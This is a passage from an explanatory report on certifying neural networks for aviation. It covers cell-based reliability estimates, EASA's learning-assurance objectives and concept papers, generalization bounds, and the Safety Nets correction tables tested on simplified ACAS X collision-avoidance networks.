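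Images are much harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range into 250 parts gives 62,500 cells for two inputs and 15.6 million for three. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a second network to compress each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16. They also examined only the cells that occur most often. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 took about 43 hours. The researchers did not calculate confidence limits for either image collection.

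The CIFAR-10 estimate is nearly three times the test failure rate because it includes slightly altered images, on which that network often fails. Whether it is a better guide to reliability depends on how often such alterations occur in use. The method assumes that all inputs within a small region are equally likely, but real variations, such as changes in lighting, may not be.

Zhao and colleagues suggest examining enough cells to cover, say, 99 per cent of the operational profile and counting the rest as failures. For the obstacle classifier, the estimated failure rate would then be at least 1 per cent, ten times the permitted rate, even if the network made no errors in the cells examined. An acceptance test on 2,995 random images can support the required limit without using cells, provided that people can label the images.

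### What EASA asks developers to show

Aviation regulators have to decide which of these kinds of evidence they will accept. In 2020, EASA and the company Daedalean published a report on design assurance for neural networks, with visual landing guidance as an application. Its main proposal was a W-shaped development process. Conventional aviation projects follow a V, in which engineers break the requirements down into parts on one side and verify the finished parts on the other. The W adds steps for collecting and checking data, managing the training and verifying the trained network. The engineers then convert the network into the form that will run on the aircraft's computer, and verify it again.

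A second joint report, EASA (2021), covered topics that the first left out and developed the idea of learning assurance, which adapts aviation's usual development controls to systems that learn from data.

EASA's framework distinguishes the training algorithm, the trained model, and the inference model, which is the version installed in the aircraft. An assessor can therefore ask whether the training algorithm is stable without assuming that the answer also holds for the installed network. The 2024 study for EASA rates statistical methods as suitable for judging the stability of all three. It rates formal methods as suitable only for the two models, because the training algorithm is probably too large. The rating for statistical methods seems optimistic if it refers to algorithmic stability, which black-box tests can hardly establish.

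The same study examined whether generalization bounds could serve as evidence for certification. It extended a classification of bounds begun in the 2020 report, calculated selected ones for small example networks, and applied them to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The bounds could be precise enough for moderately sized networks to give some confidence that performance on the test set would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks.

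The contractors also found that developers misunderstand the bounds. Some measures based on the size of the weights are negatively correlated with generalization, so a network with a better value may do worse on new data. The contractors recommend adding statistical tests, simulations of different scenarios and an analysis of the errors. The error analysis matters a great deal for the damage detector, whose target was 95 per cent accuracy. An overall bound can't distinguish a detector that misses 5 per cent of every kind of damage from one that finds every dent but misses most lightning strikes, though the two pose different risks.

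Issue 2 of EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in March 2024, gives guidance for systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them (Level 2). According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA's objective LM-04 requires quantifiable generalization bounds, but the compliance guidance states that bounds from statistical learning theory are typically too loose for large networks. A developer of a large network would therefore have to meet the objective another way.

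The successor, Proposed Issue 03, appeared in June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and Level 3 systems, which may operate with the human user remote or absent. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August, so the objectives could still change. Christensen and colleagues report that the proposal splits LM-04 into two objectives. S-LM-06 concerns a bound given before training, and SU-LM-14 concerns a bound given for the trained network.

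This division matters for judging a network by its class. Before training, a developer can rely only on class-level evidence, meaning what is known about the architecture, the training procedure and the planned data. The obstacle classifier's bound, calculated from its number of weights, is vacuous and would not help with the first objective. After training, the developer can also use measurements of the actual network. Christensen and colleagues consider learning theory still too loose to satisfy S-LM-06 for large networks, but think other evidence can satisfy SU-LM-14.

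The concept papers prepare for rules that EASA is drafting separately. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving towards requirements for particular domains of aviation. Developers have meanwhile shown that some networks can meet existing standards. Christensen and colleagues cite a classifier for runway signs at assurance level C, the third most demanding, but they consider standard methods insufficient for the two levels above it.

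### Checking every point on a grid

Christensen and colleagues propose Safety Nets for applications where a single mistake could be catastrophic. The method uses a table to correct a network's wrong answers on a grid of situations. They tried it on simplified versions of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system.

ACAS X was designed around a table that gives the value of each possible manoeuvre in each situation. The original table needs hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB (about 4.3 GB) of memory. Christensen and colleagues mention a current flight computer with 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table in less space, but an inaccurate network could issue an instruction to turn towards the other aircraft.

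The horizontal system, HCAS, advises on turns. It has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to the closest approach and five possible previous pieces of advice. Each network has three hidden layers of 100 units and takes as input the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft. The vertical system, VCAS, advises on climbing and descending. Each of its nine networks has five hidden layers of 100 units and takes as input the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time to the closest approach. The table gives the results, with memory in MiB (about a million bytes each).

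| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues trained each network on the entire grid and then tested it on the same points. This does no harm here because the grid contains every input the network will ever receive, but it would be a serious mistake for the obstacle classifier. They also kept the best of five training runs for each network. This does not bias the results, as it normally would, because they checked every answer of the network they kept.

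The exhaustive check is much stronger than a generalization bound. If one treats the grid as a random sample and counts 32 bits for each weight, the compression formula bounds a vertical network's failure rate at about 36 per cent. The networks were wrong at 2.2 per cent of points, and the correction table reduces this to zero. For a horizontal network, the bound exceeds 200 per cent, which is vacuous. At the speed that Christensen and colleagues measured on an ordinary processor, running the vertical system on all 36.5 million points would take about half an hour.

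The argument doesn't depend on the class of the network. Christensen and colleagues compared several architectures and found that the choice affected only the amount of memory. A poor network only leaves more errors for the table to correct.

The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare both Safety Nets with a 4 GiB table and report that the horizontal system's is almost a thousand times smaller and the vertical system's about eighteen times smaller, but that table belongs to a much larger system. A list of the correct advice at each point of their own grids, with one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. The Safety Nets take more, at 4.76 and 222.83 MiB. The list would give identical advice, because the software rounds every situation to the nearest grid point before using the network.

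A better format for the corrections could reduce the vertical Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, and the method might save more on a full-scale system. However, Christensen and colleagues warn that the sizes they report do not show how large a production version would be. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at exactly 200 feet per second, whereas the standard for the real system covers speeds up to about 1,000. The researchers estimate that a comparable grid for the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 for one HCAS network.

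Rounding to the nearest point also limits the guarantee. The vertical grid has no points between 3,000 and 4,000 feet of altitude difference, so the system treats an aircraft 3,400 feet above as if it were 3,000 feet above. The advice is correct for 3,000 feet, but the check doesn't establish that it is correct for 3,400. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points instead of rounding.

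An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, avoided this gap by combining the method with formal verification. Its developers divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. They used abstract interpretation first, then slower solvers on the boxes it left undecided. Where they could not prove agreement, the system used the table. The best two networks agreed with the table in about 95 to 96 per cent of cases. The guarantee covers continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to the closest approach.

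Both versions need a small input space, because engineers must check every point or every box. That is possible with three or four inputs but not with 4,096 pixels. Both also need a trusted reference. If the collision-avoidance table gave bad advice in some situation, the Safety Net would reproduce it exactly and pass the check. For the obstacle classifier, the reference would have to contain the correct label for every possible image, and a developer with such a table would not need to train a network.
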